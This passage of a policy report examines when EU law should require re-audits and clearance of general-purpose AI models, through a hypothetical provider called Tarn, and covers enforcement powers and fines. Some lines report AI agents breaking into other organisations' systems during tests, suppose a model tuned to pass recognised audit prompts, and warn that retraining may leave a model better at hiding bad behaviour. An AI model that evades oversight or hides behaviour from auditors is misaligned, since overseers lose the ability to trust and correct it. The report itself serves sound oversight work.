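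One remedy is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that signs each response with a key tied to the exact weights and settings. Auditors could then confirm which configuration produced each response without seeing the weights. But Tarn would have to set this up honestly, and AI services do not yet have the key management to do this at commercial scale. Auditors could instead compare answers to the same prompts, which does not require such a system, but a provider that recognises the prompts can tune its model to pass.

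Once the auditors can tell what has changed, they need to know whether it matters. The validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues recommend can help if the audit report connects each one to the conclusions that lapse with it:

| Validity condition | Change that breaks it | What lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The weights match the recorded hash | Further training or compression | All results from testing the model, until a comparison shows no material difference |
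| Tasks use at most ten times the standard token budget | A larger budget | The capability results |
| The only tools are web browsing and code execution | A tool that sends e-mail or makes payments | The results on cyberattacks and loss of control |
| The filter is version 3.2 or an approved successor | Looser filter settings | The finding that specialists needed 30 hours to get past it |
| Only vetted customers can use the developer interface | Opening it to everyone | The judgement that misuse through the interface is unlikely |

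### Changes that nobody announces

Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (November 2026) measured how quickly an audit result can go out of date. Language models acted as a venture capital investor, reading a start-up pitch and a founder's profile, then deciding whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, gender and university varied. Each run tested one model on one pitch with 216 profiles, repeated 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests. Facchini collected data in September 2025, exactly a year later, and in October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total to models from five providers.

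By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired two of the four original models, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was left, under a dated name that should refer to a fixed version. Facchini sent it the same prompts as in 2025 and got a different pattern of answers. The model had favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations of the amount invested in 2025, and by 0.37 a year later. Its preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. Five weeks after that, the university figure was 0.38, so it had changed much less in those five weeks than in the year before.

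The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is fairly strong (p = 0.005 for all nine effects together), but no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini also had no record of which model actually produced the 2025 responses. The experiment therefore shows that the answers under this model name changed, but not why.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the main pitch and persisted in the newer models, though sometimes in another form. Among the founders that DeepSeek's model chose to fund, the funding gap between elite and other universities shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have reported progress. A partial re-audit should therefore always include a few tests that the earlier audit did not use.

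Facchini also examined the public documents of six companies. Their stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both had a six-month policy but gave three months' notice for the models in the study. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in its changelog, but nothing in the responses indicated the switch.

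The experiment tested fairness in one invented task, so it is not evidence that safety filters weaken over time. But it shows that a dated model name does not guarantee that an audit result stays valid, and the same applies to a test of Tarn's filter. Facchini recommends re-auditing models after they change, requiring providers to announce changes, and including the model version in every response. The AI Office could require the last two as conditions of clearance.

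### Measure 7.6 of the Code

Signatories of the Code already have to update their Model Report between the fixed dates if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting the model's risks. Measure 7.6 of the AI Office's Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come true.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, or will change, for example through further training, new tools or more running compute.
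- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate.

Normally the signatory must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. But if the signatory itself changes the model, it must complete both the new report and the full risk assessment behind it before making the change available on the market. If Tarn wanted to launch autonomous tools on 1 December, it would have to identify, analyse and accept their risks by then, and record in a changelog how and why the report had changed.

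An audit law could borrow this list almost unchanged. But under the Code, Tarn itself decides whether its reasons still hold, at a time when it has a new feature to sell. The Office may also see the result only after customers have the feature, because Tarn has five business days to hand over a confirmed update, or longer under the Code's good-faith exception. The list's examples omit weakened safeguards. The general test would cover them, since Tarn's reasons depend on its filter, but a law should list them explicitly.

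### One model for its whole life

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, both before and after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under the guidelines, Tarn 2 remains the same model however much Tarn trains it afterwards.

This is sensible for duties that apply all the time, because Tarn cannot escape them by calling an update a new model or a new model an update. But it would create a gap in a clearance law. Tarn places Tarn 2 on the market only once, so if clearance applied only then, Tarn could get the model cleared and update it for years without further clearance. The law should require clearance for a named version and a new decision after a major update. This would fit well with the guidelines, which already suggest more thorough risk assessments "before key decisions in the lifecycle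 of the model".

The guidelines' threshold for modified models, a third of the original training compute, indicates when another company that modifies Tarn 2 becomes the provider of the modified model. It is not a test for major updates by the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says the threshold applies only to downstream companies, not the original provider.

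Suppose Tarn 2 has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The company in Bremen would become a provider if it modified the model using more than a third of that, 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is enough for about 6.7 trillion tokens of further training. If the company didn't know the original compute and couldn't estimate it, the Commission would instead set the limit at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Above the limit, the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

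The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It reasonably spares small companies from duties meant for model developers, but it would be a very bad way to decide when Tarn must test again, since Tarn could train Tarn 2 on trillions of tokens about hacking without reaching it.

It is also not always clear which of the two companies has modified the model. If Bremen fine-tunes Tarn 2 through Tarn's interface, Tarn still controls the weights. The guidelines treat control of the weights as a possible factor in deciding who has modified the model, so the change may count as Tarn's. An audit of a fine-tuning service should therefore test what customers can do with it, including whether they can remove the model's refusals.

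### Substantial modification in Article 3(23)

The AI Act has a legal test for important changes, but it applies to AI systems rather than models. Under Article 3(23), which Osborne Clarke reproduces as it stands after the July 2026 amendments, a change made after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

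Neither effect makes sense for Tarn 2 itself, because the high-risk requirements do not apply to models and a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The test could apply to Tarn's face-identification product, which is a system. If a new version of Tarn 2 made the product less accurate at recognising people, Tarn might have to repeat the product's assessment, but it would have no equivalent duty for the model.

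Lawmakers could still borrow the structure and define a major update as an unplanned change that affects either the reasons the model was cleared or the conditions of its use.

### Four tests for a major update

Added compute is the easiest thing to measure, because the provider has records of it before the update is ready. But even a small amount can greatly change what a model can do. If Tarn trains Tarn 2 on two billion tokens of break-in exercises, it adds about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.01% of the original compute. That may be enough to teach the model a useful new attack. New tools and looser filters take no training compute. A large training run is a good reason to look closer, but an update should never be exempt because it used little compute.

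Measured capability is much closer to what matters. The difficulty is that scores vary by chance. Suppose the auditors give Tarn 2 200 new problems of equal difficulty before and after an update, and its true success rate stays at 70%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.046, or about 9 problems

An unchanged model would therefore gain or lose more than 18 problems about once in 20 comparisons. A rise from 140 to 148 is weak evidence of any change, but a rule that ignored every change below 18 would miss some real improvements. Using the same problems several times reduces the noise, as long as Tarn has not trained on them. A rise of eight problems deserves more attention if the model was just below the limit for clearance.

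New tools and new users can make a model more dangerous without raising its score on any existing test. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent e-mail becomes more dangerous when it can also send ten thousand of them. Opening the developer interface to the public leaves the model unchanged but removes the vetting that Tarn relied on. This test for re-audit is easy to apply because Tarn must announce such changes to its customers anyway. It would also cover many trivial changes, such as adding a tool that only reads the weather forecast, so the auditors would need to sort them quickly.

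Weakened safeguards are easier to overlook. Suppose customers complain that the filter blocks ordinary chemistry homework, and Tarn loosens one setting. The change takes a minute, uses no training compute and doesn't change the model's abilities. But if the filter now misses one harmful request in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, this may be the most dangerous update of the year. Moving half the monitoring team to another product could have a similar effect.

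No single test is good enough, so a law should treat an update as major if it fails any of them. The validity conditions then determine how much of the audit to repeat. Tarn would run a short screen before each release and send the results to the AI Office. Auditors would check a random sample of the updates Tarn classed as minor.

### Change plans approved in advance

Tarn can predict many of its updates months ahead, so they can be examined together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a change control plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without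 a new application for each one.

The changes have to stay within the authorised plan and the device's intended use. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA also wants them to be specific and testable, so a manufacturer could not just reserve the right to "improve accuracy". *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance includes a flowchart and sets out when a change still requires a new submission.

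A plan for Tarn 2 might cover new filter versions that block more requests, small corrections to the system instructions, and training that makes the model refuse more reliably. For each change, the plan would name the tests, the required results and a way to restore the old version within an hour. Tarn would send the results to the Office and release the update the same day. If a result fell outside the agreed range, the plan would no longer apply.

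Under the AI Office's Code, signatories already provide some of the information a change plan would need. In the Model Report, they describe in general terms how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards they plan. A change plan could also reasonably cover six months, because Tarn can hardly predict its updates beyond that.

Medical devices are an easier case because a device that looks for tumours in X-rays has one job, and its makers can measure how well it does that job. But extra training on programming may unexpectedly make Tarn 2 better at breaking into networks. A plan for a general-purpose model therefore has to limit the results of changes as well as the kinds of change, and the tests must cover abilities that the update was not meant to affect. Reviewing such a plan would also take auditors' time during the first audit, when they have least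 to spare.

### Five updates to Tarn 2

| Update | Re-audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A safety patch: a new filter version blocks three known attacks; the weights stay the same | None, if the change plan covers it | It only adds restrictions. Tarn reports it, and auditors check a sample later. |
| A small training run lifts cyber ability past a limit | Full | The weights have changed, and the clearance assumed a less capable model. |
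| The token budget rises from ten to 30 times the standard | Partial | The weights and filter are the same, but no auditor has tested the model at this budget. |
| New tools let the model work overnight, send e-mail and buy computing time | Full | It can now do things that neither the tests nor the safeguards covered. |
| A compressed version runs on cheaper hardware | Partial | Its abilities should be similar, but the refusals may have suffered. |

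The auditors would have to repeat the capability and safeguard tests for all the main risks even if the training run in the second row used only 0.01% of the original compute, because training on one subject can affect the model's behavior on others. A full re-audit can still reuse recent findings about governance and security, which saves perhaps two weeks.

For the larger budget, the auditors would mainly rerun the capability tests and check whether the score is still rising. If the score crosses a limit, the partial re-audit becomes a full one. Testing a wide range of budgets at the start saves Tarn time later. For example, an increase from the standard budget to five times the standard would need no re-audit, because the auditors have already tested up to ten times the standard.

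Whether the autonomous tools require a full re-audit is less clear. Tarn could argue that only the tools need testing because the weights are unchanged. But if the model can work all night without supervision, the auditors have to reconsider what an attacker could make it do, whether the filter checks its actions as well as its words, and how quickly staff could stop it, which covers most of the original audit. A tool that just reads a calendar might need only two days of tests.

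Compression, also called quantisation, stores each weight with less precision. The auditors should send the same few hundred prompts to the original and compressed versions, repeat the attacks on the safeguards and run a shorter capability test. If Tarn published the compressed weights, the auditors would also have to consider who could now afford to run the model. In distillation, Tarn would train a separate, smaller model on Tarn 2's answers. That model needs a full audit, even if the Commission treats it as part of the same lifecycle.

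With a system like this, two full re-audits of ten weeks each and four partial ones of two weeks each would take 28 weeks a year instead of 65. That is still a lot for a small company, but the partial re-audits would rarely need more than three auditors.

### One large update in small pieces

Auditors should compare each update with the last audited version, because comparing it with the previous update allows the same drift as comparing each new model with its predecessor. Suppose a rise of 20 problems triggers a re-audit, and Tarn releases four updates that each add eight to an audited score of 140. No single update adds 20, but the third brings the score to 164, which is 24 above the audited version and triggers a re-audit.

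Likewise, when Tarn adds a tool, the auditors should look at the whole configuration and not just at the latest addition. Tarn might add a calendar in October, e-mail in November and overnight work in December. Each addition looks modest, but together they produce an assistant that can contact thousands of people while everyone at Tarn is asleep.

Companies also have good reasons to release small updates, which are easier to test and undo. More updates mean more chances of a false alarm, however. If each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a change, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 updates is:

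1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the auditors independently repeat the test before they act, the chance of two false signals in a row is 0.25% per update, or about 5% over all 20. A law should require this repeat test. Otherwise a careful company that releases an update every two weeks would face more needless audits than one that saves its changes for a single risky release.

### Urgent safety fixes

A re-audit can also do harm if it delays a repair. Suppose attackers find a way past the filter and get 40 dangerous answers a day. Tarn has a fix ready, and a partial re-audit would take 20 days. There is a 5% chance that the fix backfires and raises the number to 120 a day until someone notices, which takes five days:

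Wait for the re-audit: 40 × 20 = 800 dangerous answers

Release now and check afterwards: 0.05 × 120 × 5 = 30

Even if nobody noticed a bad fix for the full 20 days, waiting would be safer only if the fix had more than a one-in-three chance of backfiring. The figures are invented, but the gap is so wide that Tarn should almost always release first.

Tarn could instead take the model offline during the re-audit, which would stop the attacks but also cut off every customer. Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to Facchini. Anthropic then redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Nearly three weeks without a model may be acceptable for a severe risk, but a company that expected such a wait after every repair might be slower to admit a problem.

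Measure 7.6 probably allows a quick fix. It requires the full assessment before release only if the change itself undermines the reasons for accepting the risks, and a fix should strengthen them. The company may still have to update its report because it discovered the attack, but it has a reasonable amount of time to do so. A re-audit law should state the exception for fixes clearly, so that Tarn's staff don't have to consult a lawyer while attackers are exploiting the vulnerability.

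The exception should cover only changes that add restrictions or return to an earlier version that is still safe. Tarn would notify the AI Office the same day, and auditors would check the fix within ten working days. If Tarn bundled the fix with a new payment tool, the tool would have to wait. Fixes that retrain the model need a closer look. The Code warns that training on examples of bad behavior can make later cases harder to detect, so Tarn 2 might appear to have stopped a behavior when it had only become better at hiding it. Tarn could also release such a fix immediately, but the auditors should then do a partial re-audit to test for the old behavior in new situations.

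## How the AI Office would enforce the audit duty

If an audit law were in force and Tarn launched its overnight tools without the required re-audit, the AI Office could question Tarn, test the model, request its withdrawal and fine the company. The Office has had these powers since August 2026, but they suit long investigations into loosely worded duties. If it used them one after another, Tarn might replace the model before the case ended. An audit law would therefore need a faster way to stop an uncleared release.

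### From dialogue to withdrawal

The Office would probably talk to Tarn first. The law firm WSGR expects the Office's technical compliance dialogues to continue, and perhaps intensify, now that it has formal powers. Tarn might explain that it had classed the tools as a minor update and offer to switch them off, which could settle the matter in days. The Office could also skip the dialogue and make a formal request.

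Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents it has to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. It might ask Tarn for the changelog, the test results and the date when customers first got the tools. Tarn's lawyers may answer for the company, but Tarn remains responsible for their mistakes.

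If the answer is not enough to judge compliance, the Office can consult the AI Board and evaluate the model under Article 92. Any request for access must state reasons and a deadline, according to the European Commission's edition of the text. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments for such work. In Tarn's case, an evaluation would show whether the overnight tools are dangerous, but the Office only needs to know whether they are on sale without clearance.

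*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, contains the strongest measures. The Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Tarn could restrict Tarn 2 by switching off the overnight tools, or withdraw it by no longer offering it. To recall it, Tarn would also have to deal with copies that customers already have. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request.

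Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives of foreign providers, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can make Tarn reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict or withdraw a model without such an evaluation, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. As written, the Article oddly makes it easier for the Commission to take Tarn 2 off the market than to make Tarn repair the filter. Lawmakers should add Article 55 and the clearance duty to the provisions listed in Article 93.

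Tarn could also offer commitments during a dialogue, such as keeping the tools off until the auditors finish. The Commission can make these binding and end the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behavior. Commitments would suit a company that made an honest mistake about an update, but they would suit a deliberate release much less, because Tarn could sell the tools for two months and then promise to stop.

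### The first formal requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August and, as a lawyer who represents model providers, was in a good position to know when the requests arrived. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

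One set of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned safety and went to some developers of the most advanced models, but the Commission has not said how many or which. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) applies the figure of 30 to the safety requests. Euractiv's account is more reliable on this point because it comes from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

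Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The answers would be very useful for designing an audit law. If most companies let evaluators use only the public version of a model, the Office would know that voluntary testing falls well short of the audit Tarn would need.

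According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may have misled some recipients. Mondaq explains that when the Office supervises AI *systems*, companies do not have to answer a simple request, although they can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such exception for models. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering, but Article 101 does not require this.

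### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The Commission has gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It began with informal talks in July, and both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that each company received two requests, which asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected European companies and how the company had since changed its risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November.

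Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that formal proceedings may open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could take much longer. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act within months of the law's duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

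The replies came eighteen weeks after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, which is longer than the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues estimate between major model releases. This pace may be acceptable for working out what went wrong in a test last summer, but it would be much too slow for an uncleared model that people are using every day.

The cases also show that the Commission's powers before release are uncertain, because the Act exempts research and testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Office could do little about Tarn's unreleased model until it had caused trouble. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks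 during internal research. A clearance law should state that the powers in Articles 91 to 93 cover any model whose provider has applied for clearance or announced a release in the EU.

### Interim measures

The European Commission already has one power that comes close to blocking a release. Under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation of July 2026, it may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, it must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one based on a first look at the evidence, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

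If clearance were mandatory, Tarn's case would easily meet the first condition, since the tools are on sale and the Office never cleared them. The second might be difficult to meet because nobody has audited the tools, so the Office may not know whether they could cause serious damage. If it doesn't, Tarn would benefit from having skipped the audit.

It is also doubtful whether the power belongs in this regulation. An implementing act can set out how to apply a law but cannot add to it. The regulation cites as its basis Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which covers arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that keeps a product off the market looks like more than an arrangement or a safeguard. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, provides for interim measures in the law itself.

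The Commission could answer that it needs a way to prevent harm while it prepares a case, and that Article 93 already covers restricting a model. But Article 93 provides for requests rather than orders. It does not authorise implementing acts, and the regulation does not name it as a legal basis. A provider with a valuable launch at stake would have good grounds for a challenge.

Article 5(3) also sets no maximum length for an interim measure, and it does not say whether the Commission can order one after proceedings have opened. It does not mention a hearing, although a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules where they need more protection. Ignoring an interim order is not on the list of reasons for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine Tarn for the underlying infringement instead. Lawmakers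 could close most of these gaps by moving the power into the Act, with a time limit of perhaps 30 days, a quick hearing and a fine for disobedience.

### From preliminary findings to a decision

Before it fines Tarn, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. Tarn then has at least 21 days to reply. Its reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding supporting evidence. If Tarn needs more time, it can ask for an extension before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

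Tarn can see the evidence against it only after it receives the findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they cannot show it to Tarn. They must also tell the Commission if they take a job with Tarn or a competitor within three years of the investigation. This arrangement would work well when the file contains another company's safety tests. Tarn has no right to see the Commission's or the scientific panel's internal documents, which is another reason to publish the panel's opinions on clearance.

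If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by decision. It can reopen the case if Tarn breaks a binding commitment, if the measures do not work, or if the systemic risks change significantly. It can also reopen it if the decision relied on false or incomplete information, for example if Tarn had said that only 20 customers had tried the tools when 2,000 had.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the infringement ends. If Tarn sold the uncleared tools from December 2028 to March 2029, the period would run until March 2034, but a request for information in June 2030 would restart it, moving the deadline to June 2035. The last possible date would be March 2039, ten years after the infringement ended, unless a court case had suspended the period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce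 payment restart that period too. A company that released a model without clearance is therefore unlikely to escape a fine because of the time limits, and the greater risk is that the fine comes too late to matter.

### How large a fine could be

*Article 101* in the European Commission's edition sets the maximum at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnovers of €20 billion and €200 million, the calculation is:

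0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

0.03 × €200 million = €6 million, so the €15 million figure applies

The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum takes a growing share of a company's income:

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
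| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is the same for breaking the rules, giving false information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a requested measure. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for information and access failures, although Christoph describes one of 1% or €7.5 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads the percentage as applying to the turnover of the whole group. On that reading, a small AI subsidiary of the €20 billion company could be fined up to €600 million.

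The actual fine depends on how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and it must be proportionate. A €15 million fine might bankrupt a company like Tarn, so the Commission would probably fine it much less. Tarn could challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

For large companies, the fine may be too small. Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns an extra €50 million in profit for every week its new model is on sale. Under the timetable worked out earlier, the finished model would wait about 14 weeks for the audit and the decision:

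14 × €50 million = €700 million

The company would gain more from skipping clearance than it could lose through the maximum fine, and the Commission may well impose less than the maximum. According to etailment, it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, which is under 0.3% of Alphabet's turnover. A fine of 0.3% of turnover would cost the company in this example €60 million, which it would earn back in less than nine days.

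The weekly profit of €50 million is invented, and for many models it would be much lower. A company would also have to consider its reputation and the risk of losing the model. Still, a fine for releasing without clearance should grow with every day the model stays on sale. This company gains about €7.1 million a day, so a daily penalty of €10 million would make each further day a loss. Both Article 101 and the implementing regulation mention "periodic penalty payments", but Article 101 expressly empowers the Commission to impose only fines, so lawmakers would have to add the daily penalty. They could also raise the ceiling to the 6% of turnover that Christoph gives for the Digital Services Act, or €1.2 billion for this company.

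### What a clearance law would add

| Task | Power today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the audit report and evidence | Article 91 | A duty to submit them before release |
| Test the model | Article 92 | A right to test any model that needs clearance, and access for private auditors |
| Order repairs | Article 93 | A reference to Article 55 and to clearance conditions |
| Stop an uncleared release | Article 93 and interim measures | Automatic suspension |
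| Punish the provider | Article 101 | A separate offence and daily penalties |
| Tell customers which models they may use | The list of systemic-risk models | A public register of clearances |

Today the Commission would have to show that Tarn broke a broad duty, for example by assessing the risks of the overnight tools badly, and the two sides could argue about that for years. If releasing without clearance were itself an offence, the Commission would only need to prove that the tools were on sale and that no clearance covered them. Tarn could still argue that the update was too small to need clearance, so the law needs clear tests for what counts as a major update.

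Lawmakers should also make it an offence to deceive an auditor. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers that give false information in reply to its own requests or refuse access for its evaluations. If Tarn hid a failed biology test from a private auditor, the Commission probably could not fine it on either ground.

Under automatic suspension, a provider could not offer an uncleared version, even if the Office had not yet noticed the release or written to the company. For a new model, this follows from the duty to obtain clearance. It would be too harsh for a model already in use whose clearance lapsed because of a late audit. The law could give the provider of such a model ten working days to correct the lapse, unless the auditors had found a serious danger. The Office should also be able to lift a mistaken suspension the same day.

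A public register could show customers the cleared version of a model, its permitted tools, any conditions and the date of the next audit. The bookkeeping company in Bremen could see that Tarn 2 is cleared to read files but not to work overnight. The Office would leave out details that help attackers, such as the exact weakness behind a condition. Honest companies would also benefit, because customers could tell their models apart from uncleared ones.

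### Published weights

None of these powers can bring back weights that a company has already published. Suppose 40,000 people have downloaded the weights of Tarn 2 and 95% delete them when asked. An attacker could still use any of the remaining 2,000 copies.

The Office therefore has to act before publication. A law could require providers to announce the publication date at least 20 working days ahead and give the Office the hash of the exact files. The Office would then have time to stop the release of a version that had not been cleared. A provider that published without notice should face a higher fine, since it cannot undo the infringement by withdrawing the model.

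After an unlawful publication, the Office could still reduce the damage. It could warn hospitals or power companies about particular attacks and publish the files' hash so hosting services can recognise them. It could also require Tarn to pay for an audit of what people can do with the published model. Companies that have built the model into products should get an explanation and time to replace it, because most will have done nothing wrong.

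### Providers outside the EU

A foreign provider has the same duties as Tarn if it places a model on the EU market. Under Article 91, the provider or its representative in the EU must supply the information the Commission requests. According to Arab48, some of the August requests went to Chinese companies, so the Commission is not limiting itself to companies with large European offices.

Decisions are harder to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Europe. Suppose a developer in Singapore offers an uncleared model through its website and ignores every letter. The Commission can impose a fine but may never collect it. Under Article 93, it can request a withdrawal only from the provider. A clearance law should also let it order cloud services and app stores in the EU to stop selling the model. These sellers would need a clear notice and a few days to comply. Some people would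 still reach the model through foreign servers, but few European businesses would build products on it.

The Commission can collect fines from large American companies because they have customers and money in Europe, but fining them may cause a political dispute. Bloomberg warns that possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the United States. Automatic suspension would help because the Commission would not have to make a new political decision each time a powerful company released an uncleared model.

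### Customers who depend on the model

On 11 September 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU could recall AI models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely but advises businesses to prepare for one. The article recommends that developers build software that can switch models through a setting, and that project managers test a second provider or a model on their own servers. The US government's block on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed how suddenly a model can become unavailable.

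Many customers will not follow this advice. A hospital that uses Tarn 2 to sort referrals might need weeks to test a replacement, and a hurried switch could harm patients. In most cases the Office should therefore start with the smallest measure that removes the danger. In Tarn's case, it could suspend the overnight tools and leave the cleared version running. The law should require providers to keep the last cleared version ready for this purpose. This would cost providers some money, but much less than customers would lose if they were all left without a model.

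Returning to an older version does not help if it has the same flaw. The Office could then stop new sales immediately and give existing customers up to 30 days to stop using the model, with longer periods for hospitals and other essential services. Tarn would have to monitor their use closely during that time. If the model is already helping attackers, 30 days may be too long, and the Office may have to cut off everyone except a few essential users.

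These exceptions make a widely used model harder to withdraw than an obscure one, although the widely used model can do more damage. A company might hurry to win important customers so that the Office would hesitate to act. To discourage this, Tarn should not profit from the extra time. The Office could require it to provide the model free of charge until its customers have switched, and to refund what they had paid in advance.

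## Whether release should wait for clearance

Suppose outside testers get past the biological filter of a large company's new model within an hour, a week before its launch, and the company has no fix. Under a clearance regime, the AI Office would refuse the model. American lawmakers and officials have adopted or proposed three weaker approaches, and under each of them the company could probably launch on the planned day:

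| Approach | Example | Who examines the model or the company | What happens to the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | Mainly the company itself | The company decides |
| Voluntary government testing | Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | The company decides |
| Compulsory audit without a block | The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Independent auditors | The company decides, unless the government issues an emergency order |
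| Clearance | The design for Tarn 2 | Assigned auditors and the AI Office | It waits for the Office's decision |

### Disclosure in California

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described it as filling a void left by Congress.

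*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Endowment's November report, gives the best argument for starting with disclosure. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims.

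Oversight under California's SB 53 so far relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic, but they also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's register of auditors may help, although nobody is required to hire an auditor.

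The report also shows how small this field is. After working on the report, one writer joined California's emergency services office, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves.

The EU would gain little by copying SB 53, because signatories of the Code already give the AI Office far more detail in their Model Reports. The evidence dilemma is a weaker argument against audits than against fixed safety limits, because audits produce evidence.

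### Voluntary testing in the United States

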